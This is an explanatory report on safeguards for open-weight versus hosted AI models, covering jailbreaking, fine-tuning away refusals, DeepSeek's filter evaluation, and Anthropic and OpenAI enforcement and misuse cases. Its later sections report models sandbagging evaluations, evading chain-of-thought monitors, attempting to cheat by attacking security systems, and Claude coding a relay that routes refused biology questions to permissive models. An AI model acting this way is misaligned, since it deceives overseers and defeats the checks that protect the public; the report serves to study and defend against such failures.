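# Deployment guidance and enforced safeguards for open-weight reasoning models

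## Open weights, hosted services and what bypass means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Their developers keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. A model offered this way is a hosted service. Running downloaded weights on owned or rented hardware is called self-hosting.

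Several of the best-known open releases since January 2025 are reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

Developers protect such models with two kinds of safeguard. Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the weights, especially refusing harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights and include input and output filters, monitoring, rate limits and account bans. A safeguard is enforced when a provider operates it and the user cannot simply switch it off. People who download a model get its model-level safeguards but not its system-level ones, which explains nearly every difference between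 a hosted model and a published one.

### What a download contains

Most of a download is one or more very large files of numbers. It also includes a description of the model's architecture, which software uses to arrange the numbers, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Most developers add code for running the model, a licence, and a document, often called a model card, that describes the model's abilities and limits.

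Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who release a model's weights publish neither the training code nor the training data, so "open-weight" describes these releases better than "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but none for training them, and with a restrictive licence. Bengio and colleagues also describe a seven-step scale of access. At the first step, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next three steps give access through a single application, through an API, and through an API that also allows fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). The last three are kinds of open release. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are at the fifth step, with weights available for download. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, is at the sixth, which adds data and code under use restrictions. The seventh removes those restrictions.

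The developer also keeps everything that surrounds the model in its own service, including the filters, account records, logs and staff who read the alerts. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring from the provider, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), while open-weight models often arrive as bare files. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the recipient has to install it and leave it running. OpenAI writes "system cards" for its hosted products, but it gave its open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 a "model card" because other people would build the systems around them.

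Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Even the signatories of the open letter against prohibiting open weights, which Microsoft published in July 2026, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. This also attracts customers because, as Shivam observes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, an organisation can keep running its copy after the developer has withdrawn the model or changed the commercial terms.

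### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a hosted service for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. The service first checks the account and rejects the request if the user is banned or has exceeded the rate limit. An input filter, typically a separate and smaller model, then checks the request and may block it. If the request passes, the main model works through its chain of thought and either answers or, because of its safety training, refuses. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, and the provider can have it check the chain of thought too. The service also keeps a record of requests for monitoring, which lets the provider spot patterns that no single request would reveal, such as forty requests for slightly different bank emails. The provider can then investigate the account and close it.

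Now suppose the same person types the same words into a copy of the model on their own machine. Because the user runs the program, there is no account check or outside monitoring, and neither filter is present unless the user installed it. The request goes straight to the model, which may well refuse because it has the same training as the hosted version. If it answers, the user sees the output, including the chain of thought, and no one else has a record of it.

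Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from the developer's side in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their guidance for closed models relies on three controls: checks on who the user is, limits on what may pass in and out of the API, and oversight of where and how models run. They explain that all three require a developer who controls the interface between user and model. Once the weights are released, they write, safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply. Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework and so acknowledges this limit despite its commercial interest in openness. "Only" is slightly too strong by the framework's own account, because if a developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, copies of the model lack that knowledge too.

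The difference grows over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. If a new trick defeats a hosted model's refusals, the provider can change its filter for all users the next day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version just as quickly, but people who have the old version decide whether to replace it, and those who want to use the flaw will keep it.

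Enforced safeguards fail quite often. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made progress against attempts to get round them, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Tse and colleagues add that customers who fine-tune a hosted model through its API can override its guardrails. Whether a safeguard is enforced also depends on who runs the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model and offers it to its staff behind filters and logs has become a provider itself. It enforces those safeguards on its employees, but its administrators can change them, because nobody enforces safeguards on whoever runs a copy of a published model.

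In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how you deal with it, and others let you take it home. With an open-weight model, he says, the safeguards "are gone" and "effectively meaningless". He is right about the filters and monitoring, but he overstates the loss of the model's refusals, which stay in place until someone defeats or removes them.

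### Three senses of "bypass"

"Model bypass" has no settled definition. The nearest term with a fixed meaning is jailbreaking, which Bengio and colleagues define as generating and submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. That definition covers only prompts, but people also use "bypass" when a safeguard was never running or when someone has removed it from the model. A wider definition that covers all these cases is getting a model's output without the protection of one or more safeguards, because they are absent, defeated or removed.

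The simplest case is absence, where nobody runs the filter. DeepSeek, for example, places a filter around R1 in its hosted service, but a person who downloads R1 gets the model without it. The user has broken nothing, needs no skill, and may not even know that the filter exists. The refusals trained into the weights remain, as do any gaps the developer left in the model's knowledge, but there is no second check of the answer and no record of the request.

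Users can also get past a model's refusals through prompts alone, without changing its weights. This is called jailbreaking, and it happens with both hosted and downloaded models. In a hosted service, the output filter can still catch the answer, monitoring can still flag the account, and the provider can fix the weakness. A private copy has none of these protections unless the operator added them. In both cases the model's training is intact, so it will probably refuse the next harmful request if the user asks in the ordinary way.

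The most thorough kind of bypass changes the model's weights, which removes its refusals for every request and for everyone who uses that version. It requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested 21 popular open-weight language models and found that all of them could be altered in this way despite their built-in protections. Any filter that a deployer (the person or organisation that puts the model to use) runs around the altered model still works, because it checks text regardless of which weights produced it. Filtering of the training data also survives the change. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that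 the model never learned. They add that a model that can search documents or use tools may still be given the missing knowledge while it runs.

Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless and widely used. A firm that trains a model on its own customer letters may therefore deploy a version with weaker refusals, and may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

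### A worked example

To illustrate how the layers combine, suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 90% of them, and an output filter stops 80% of the answers it does give. The model answers 100 requests, the filter stops 80 of those answers, and 20 get through.

| Set-up (invented example) | Answers the model gives | Answers the filter stops | Harmful answers that get through |
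|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, refusals and filter | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Copy with refusals, no filter | 100 | none | 100 |
| Copy without refusals, with filter | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Copy with neither | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |

If *r* is the share of requests that the model refuses and *f* is the share of answers that the filter stops, the share that gets through is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *f*), here 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Removing the filter makes this share five times larger, removing the refusals makes it ten times larger, and removing both makes it fifty times larger. Everyone who downloads the model and runs the files unchanged is running it without the filter.

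The same formula applies to jailbreaking. A filter matters most when the model's refusals fail. Suppose a wording trick lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 40%, so the model answers 600 of 1,000 requests. In the hosted service, the filter stops 480 of those answers and 120 get through. On an unfiltered copy, all 600 get through.

The example assumes that the filter catches 80% of harmful answers whichever model produces them, which may not hold. The few harmful answers that a well-trained model gives may be disguised or borderline, and so harder for a filter to catch. A model without refusals would produce many blunt answers that a filter catches easily, so fewer than 200 would get through. But more than 200 could get through if the developer tuned the filter on the original model's style and the altered version writes differently. The example also leaves out the account check and the monitoring.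 A hosted service would stop an account that sent hundreds of harmful requests before it reached a thousand, so the figure of 20 overstates how many harmful answers the user would get there.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software to estimate it. The software is meant to measure a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its capacity to give accurate and usable instructions in response to harmful requests. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing it would itself be hazardous. The toolkit therefore estimates these capabilities by multiplying the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests by its accuracy on a multiple-choice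 test of related but harmless knowledge.

In the example, the intact model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the stripped one with all of them. If both score 60% on the knowledge test, multiplying compliance by score gives 0.06 and 0.60, a gap of 0.54. For a less capable model with identical refusals and a score of 40%, the products are 0.04 and 0.40, a gap of 0.36. Equally good refusals therefore hide more harmful capability in the more capable model. This agrees with Dombrowski and colleagues' measurements of the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, in which the gap widened as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

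The test offers four choices, so a model that answered at random would still score about 25% and show an estimated gap of more than 0.2 at these refusal rates. The estimate is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous one of them is. It also leaves out filters, since it compares a model that refuses with one that does not.

Even so, the idea changes what a developer needs to test before publication. Users of a hosted service interact with the intact system, so it is reasonable to test that system. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess the capability a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights. Better refusals make the intact model safer but don't change what it can do once its safeguards are removed. Only measures that reduce what the model knows, such as filtering the training data, also limit the model in that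 state. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control over the model's surroundings each one requires. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge and train a model to refuse before release. Filters and other monitors need someone in charge of the running system, and developers can keep malicious people away from the model altogether only while access is closed.

### Advice, licence terms, law and control

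After a developer publishes a model's weights, both the developer and governments still have some influence over how people use them. There are four ways to shape that use, which differ in who has to act and what happens when a recipient ignores them.

| Way of shaping use | Who acts | If the recipient ignores it | What can still change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The developer writes it; the deployer carries it out | Nothing happens to the deployer, though others may suffer harm | The developer can publish new advice |
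| Licence term | The developer sets it; the developer or its lawyers pursue breaches | The recipient may lose the right to use the model or face a claim, if the developer finds out | The developer can set new terms for later versions |
| Legal duty | A government sets it; an authority or a court applies it | A fine, an order or a prosecution, if the authority can find and reach the person | A government can pass new rules that also cover old copies |
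| Enforced control | The provider runs it | The request fails or the account closes | The provider can change it at once for its own service, and not at all for downloaded copies |

Deployment guidance is a developer's advice on how to run its model safely. It may tell a deployer to put a filter between the model and its users, to hide the chain of thought from them, or to test the model again after fine-tuning. A licence can turn the same recommendations into conditions, but this makes less practical difference than it seems to, because someone has to notice a breach. Tse and colleagues describe developers who can neither observe what people do with downloaded weights nor trace an abuse back to its source. A large company with a legal department will read the licence, but an anonymous fraudster has no reason to.

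Law reaches further than a licence because it binds people who never accepted any terms. It can place duties on the developer, the deployer or the platforms in between, and it can still apply after the weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held accountable when one party publishes a model, another removes its safeguards and a third uses it to do harm. Law, like a licence, usually works after the misuse has happened, and of the four measures only an enforced control stops the user from getting the answer.

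Advice is the weakest of the four on paper, but it can help deployers who want to be safe, even though it cannot restrain the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can "trivially" disable the external safeguards that developers ship with open weights. It adds that these safeguards are still useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that other developers can build into their products. If the developer supplies a filter and explains how to run it, a clinic that wants a safe assistant for its patients moves from the second row of the worked example to the first, from 100 harmful answers to 20. The person who wants the bank email reads the same instructions and leaves the filter off.

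How much this weakness matters depends on how many people want to remove safeguards and are able to. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive. But lack of skill is a limited barrier, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for others to download. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common search term for versions without refusals. Hardware is a longer-lasting barrier for the largest models, which need substantial computing power, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models run on ordinary machines, and the versions without safeguards are as easy to use as the originals.

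## How Anthropic and OpenAI enforce safeguards in their hosted services

Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on their own computers, so they can read each request, refuse it, store it and compare it with earlier requests from the same account. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts leading developers' defences into five practices. Any developer can filter training data, train a model to refuse and test it before release. The other two practices, monitoring and access control, take place during deployment and are possible only on a service the developer runs.

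### Checks on requests, answers and accounts

Both companies rely on classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, such as requests for help with a weapon and everything else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that examine what users type and judge Claude's answers, before or after the user receives them. A check after delivery cannot withhold the answer, but it can still lead investigators to the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, the generation before its current flagship. These check the numbers a model computes internally for signs of misuse.

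SC Media quotes OpenAI as saying that, instead of refusing a flagged request, it may send the prompt to a safer or less capable model or pass the case on for enforcement. Software and staff then consider how severe the conduct is, whether the user has done it before and what the law requires.

Providers can also inspect a model's chain of thought. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it monitors all external use of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that involves tools, such as running commands or browsing. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for anything the user did not authorise. If they find something, ChatGPT or the coding product Codex may ask the user to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. These monitors guard mainly against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deleting a customer's files after misreading instructions.

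Providers also close accounts in bulk. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. Both totals cover breaches of any Anthropic policy, including its rule against use from unsupported countries, so they are not a count of dangerous misuse.

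### Anthropic's biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, their countries and the details of the biological agents they studied, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. Much of this biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can help produce a vaccine or a weapon.

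In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. It blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff investigated further because the application suggested the researchers were civilians yet placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid where its traffic came from, used a service that stores no conversations, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

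Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays, and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks the platform's developer was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

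Another researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Both belong to the company's weakest class and carry lighter safeguards. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards didn't stop the project, but they made Claude less useful to it. They had this effect only because the less guarded models were also less capable.

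The classifiers did much less in the remaining cases. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Opus 5, a far stronger model, to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. Two more researchers designed venom peptides and toxins with little interference from the classifiers. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to screen new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. It banned these two users for reaching Claude from unsupported regions, not for their research.

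Anthropic concludes that filters cannot determine a user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is to limit them to verified users and store conversations to help find misuse. The cases support the conclusion about filters better than the proposed solution. Several of the people involved worked at real institutions on funded projects, so verifying that they were scientists would not have excluded them. Anthropic would also have to judge the institution and its purposes, which is harder for a software company.

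Anthropic is the only source for these claims, and outsiders cannot check the cases because it gives no names or places. The company has a commercial interest in showing that monitoring works, although it also reports its own failures in some detail. CBS News points out that Anthropic could make the disclosure partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

### GPT-6 Astra and its levels of access

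OpenAI already sorts users in this way for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

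OpenAI began the release two days later. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Daybreak gives vetted defenders cyber capabilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. In August, OpenAI had split the programme into two tiers and given the higher one a more powerful model for security work, as Moon reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* calls the tiers Blue and Red.

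What Astra will do therefore depends on who is asking.

| User | Access to Astra's cyber capabilities |
|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI assesses as higher risk | Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and monitoring takes in more context |
| Ordinary customer | Astra refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Organisation with Daybreak Blue access | Advanced defensive work, after the first testers |
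| Selected tester | Advanced cyber work from the start |

OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter, and the company decides which accounts get the stricter version.

Astra is also harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods, so it is in the weights, unlike the account checks and the Daybreak tiers.

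Vetted access has helped some defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. ENISA used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's CERT Polska found six in the operating system of a widely sold router brand, and the manufacturer fixed them. OpenAI chose these examples, and all of them involve large public bodies. They show that the scheme can work for a government agency, but a small hospital's security team may find it much harder to get access.

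### OpenAI's account of its layers

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described its overall protections in *Managing frontier AI risk*, grouping them into four layers. Alignment training shapes what the model tries to do, sandboxing confines it to an isolated environment, blocking safeguards stop a request or an action, and monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past them. The emphasis changes over a model's life. During research OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain the model. When staff begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After public release OpenAI has to guard against both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model, at a much larger scale.

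In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

Layers help most when they fail on different requests. In the earlier example, refusals and a filter together let 2% of harmful requests through. If the disguises that get requests past the model also get them past the filter, that share can rise to 10%, the same as with refusals alone. Measuring how well the layers work together therefore requires attacks on the whole system, not just a separate figure for each layer.

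### How well enforcement holds

Users cannot switch off an enforced safeguard, but they may still be able to bypass it. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that took part in the Waterloo tests of open models, published results for four leading hosted models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They found hundreds across two of the models and none in the other two, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

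FAR.AI used these results to estimate what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 for each of the two weaker models and more than $14,000 for the stronger pair, a sum many criminal groups could afford. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks rather than all of them, so a model that resisted those attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

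The spread still suggests that hosting alone does not make a model safe. All four developers control their servers, yet two of them had left cheap, reusable ways to bypass their safeguards. Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type for which defences already exist, and rival companies already use some of those defences. Hosting lets a developer enforce safeguards, but the developer still has to pay for them and keep them up to date.

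Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

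Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, Astra behaved better than Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This is reassuring about Astra's inclinations, but it doesn't make the monitor any better at catching a model that tries to evade it. If a later model behaved worse and could conceal it equally well, OpenAI would have much less warning. Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

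### What a provider can do after a failure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it, which delays the fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so their account is not independent of the leaderboard. OpenAI retests Astra against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and plans to handle new ones through a round-the-clock response programme. A corrected filter then reaches every customer at once.

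A provider can also withdraw the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public service already has systems for taking a model down. For its research computers, the company has built a separate switch called Control Room, which blocks further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a job. If Control Room fails, all requests that depend on it fail too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a milder form of withdrawal that the company used earlier in the year. After staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let a limited group back in.

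None of these measures can take back what users have already obtained. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude. Another user, based in China, was developing software for choosing military targets and had a self-hosted model running alongside Claude, and a ban would have left that model in place.

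The largest leak may be of the model's abilities. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 just to Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Anthropic is a competitor of these developers, but if its accusations are right, other companies' models already have some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic warns that distillation does not copy its safeguards.

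### What users give up

All of this monitoring requires someone to be able to read what customers write. Anthropic argues that a provider needs to retain data to find misuse, and its investigators read grant applications and progress reports that scientists had asked Claude to help write. The investigators say that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value, and they hope these insights will inform governments. When they searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, they found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the search mainly exposed people who were doing nothing wrong.

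Customers also have to trust that their text goes where the provider says. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them, including company documents and working passwords. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can check that their text never leaves it.

These safeguards also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop defensive security work, tasks with no obvious link to security, and long-running agents. It expected the checks to interfere more at launch than it ultimately wants. Anthropic restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, so the model may refuse a vaccine researcher just as it would someone planning an attack. Closed models also blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation of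 the July break-in because they misclassified it as an attack.

The provider decides which of these users to believe, where to draw the line between acceptable and risky requests, and who enters a trusted programme. It can change that line or the programme's membership without a customer's consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the company put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models and records so that they can assess its controls. They may find failures that the company missed, but OpenAI still decides which requests Astra will refuse and which users it will refuse them to.

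## DeepSeek-R1 with and without its safety filter

DeepSeek measured how much its safety filter changes the answers of R1, the reasoning model that it both hosts and publishes, by putting the same questions to the model with and without the filter. The difference between the scores is roughly the protection that a person gives up by downloading the model. The Chinese company released the weights on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on what recipients do with them. The safety evaluation appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which Nature published in September 2025, and in the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025).

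### How the filter works

DeepSeek calls the filter its risk control system. It has two main stages, starting with a keyword search. After each turn of a conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of terms common in unsafe or ethically sensitive conversations. If a term matches, it flags the conversation as potentially unsafe.

In the second stage, another model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the flagged question and R1's answer. V3 is a general-purpose model that DeepSeek built on the same base as R1 but did not train to reason at length. The system inserts the question and answer into a fixed prompt, which Guo and colleagues print in full. The prompt assigns V3 the role of content safety manager and gives it eleven rules. The first rule warns that users may have manipulated the model through role-play or leading questions, and requires V3 to fail an unsafe answer even if it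 comes with a disclaimer. Other rules cover hate speech, private data, harmful medical advice, and help with weapons, drugs, hacking or fraud. V3 first analyses in detail whether the answer complies, then lists the numbers of the rules that the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none.

The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange and show the user a standard refusal instead of R1's answer. Because V3 reviews the exchange after R1 answers, a user might see part of the answer before it disappears, but Guo and colleagues do not say whether the service holds answers back until V3 has finished.

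If "password" is on the list, the software flags the conversation containing the earlier request for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. V3 then checks the draft against the rules, classifies it as online fraud, and the system withdraws it. If no word in the request is on the list, V3 never receives the draft, however obvious the fraud. Reviewing only flagged conversations takes less computation than sending every one to a model with 671 billion parameters, but it makes the filter depend on the list's coverage.

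### The questions and the three labels

DeepSeek's main test consists of 1,120 questions. Its staff chose 28 topics under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harm to people, and ethics. The topics range from terrorism and drug-making to academic honesty and marital fidelity. The staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each topic and translated all 560 into English. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled every answer, and its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time in a sample that people also checked.

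An answer is "unsafe" if it fails to meet ethical and safety standards, and "safe" if it addresses the question, acknowledges the risk and gives the user suitable warnings. A "rejection" is either a flat refusal by the model or a standard refusal from the filter. DeepSeek ranks rejections between safe and unsafe answers because it would rather give users useful warnings than turn them away.

DeepSeek counts the filter's refusals differently in its other tests. On public benchmarks, it counts them as safe answers. For its multilingual test, it translated its own questions into 50 languages, producing a set of 9,330. A safe answer on that test earns five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. A service that refused everything would score 80% on the multilingual test and 100% on a benchmark containing only harmful requests. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that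 the service is useful.

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training and randomly combined them with its own safety questions. GPT-4o applied the same three labels, with extra guidance on spotting manipulation.

### Results

These results are from 2025, and several of the models were already old by the following summer. FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, for example, covered Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came several generations after the Anthropic and OpenAI models here. The share of safe answers is 100% minus the unsafe and rejected shares.

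| Model (2025 results) | Unsafe, ordinary questions | Rejected, ordinary questions | Unsafe, jailbreak attacks | Rejected, jailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
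| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

On ordinary questions, R1 without its filter gave about 282 unsafe answers out of 1,120, the highest share in the table. The filter reduced that to about 95, a drop of 187, but increased rejections by 243, from about 63 to 306. The other 56 or so rejections must have replaced safe answers, unless R1's answers varied between the two runs. That is a modest loss for removing two thirds of the unsafe answers. However, every question in the test concerned a sensitive subject, so the results do not show how often the filter blocks questions about subjects such as tax or cooking.

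Under jailbreak attacks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. In the formula (1 − *r*) × (1 − *f*) from the earlier worked example, *f* is the share of harmful answers that the filter stops. If unsafe answers count as harmful, *f* is about 0.66 for ordinary questions and 0.95 under attack. The model alone gave unsafe answers more often under attack, but the filter stopped enough of them that the service gave a smaller share of unsafe answers under attack than on ordinary questions.

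This has several plausible explanations. Jailbreak instructions may contain words on the keyword list, which would send more conversations to V3. V3's rules also begin with an instruction to look for manipulation. R1's answers under attack may also have been more blatantly harmful, and so easier to recognise than a biased remark in an otherwise acceptable answer. Guo and colleagues do not report how many conversations each stage caught, so their figures cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

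The figures for other companies' models include whatever external filters those companies run. The fairest comparison for o1 or Claude is therefore R1 with its filter, and there are no figures for the closed models without theirs. DeepSeek wrote the questions, chose the attacks and built the filter. Its staff may have improved the filter using similar material, so the 4.3% could be lower than it would be on unfamiliar attacks.

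Guo and colleagues describe R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for ordinary questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, and for the language test, where R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and GPT-4o 75.2%. Under jailbreak attacks, however, the unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues also write that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. With the filter, only 6.6% of its answers on that subject were unsafe. Without it, 28.9% were, the highest rate of any model tested, so the praise applies to DeepSeek's service and not to the model that people download.

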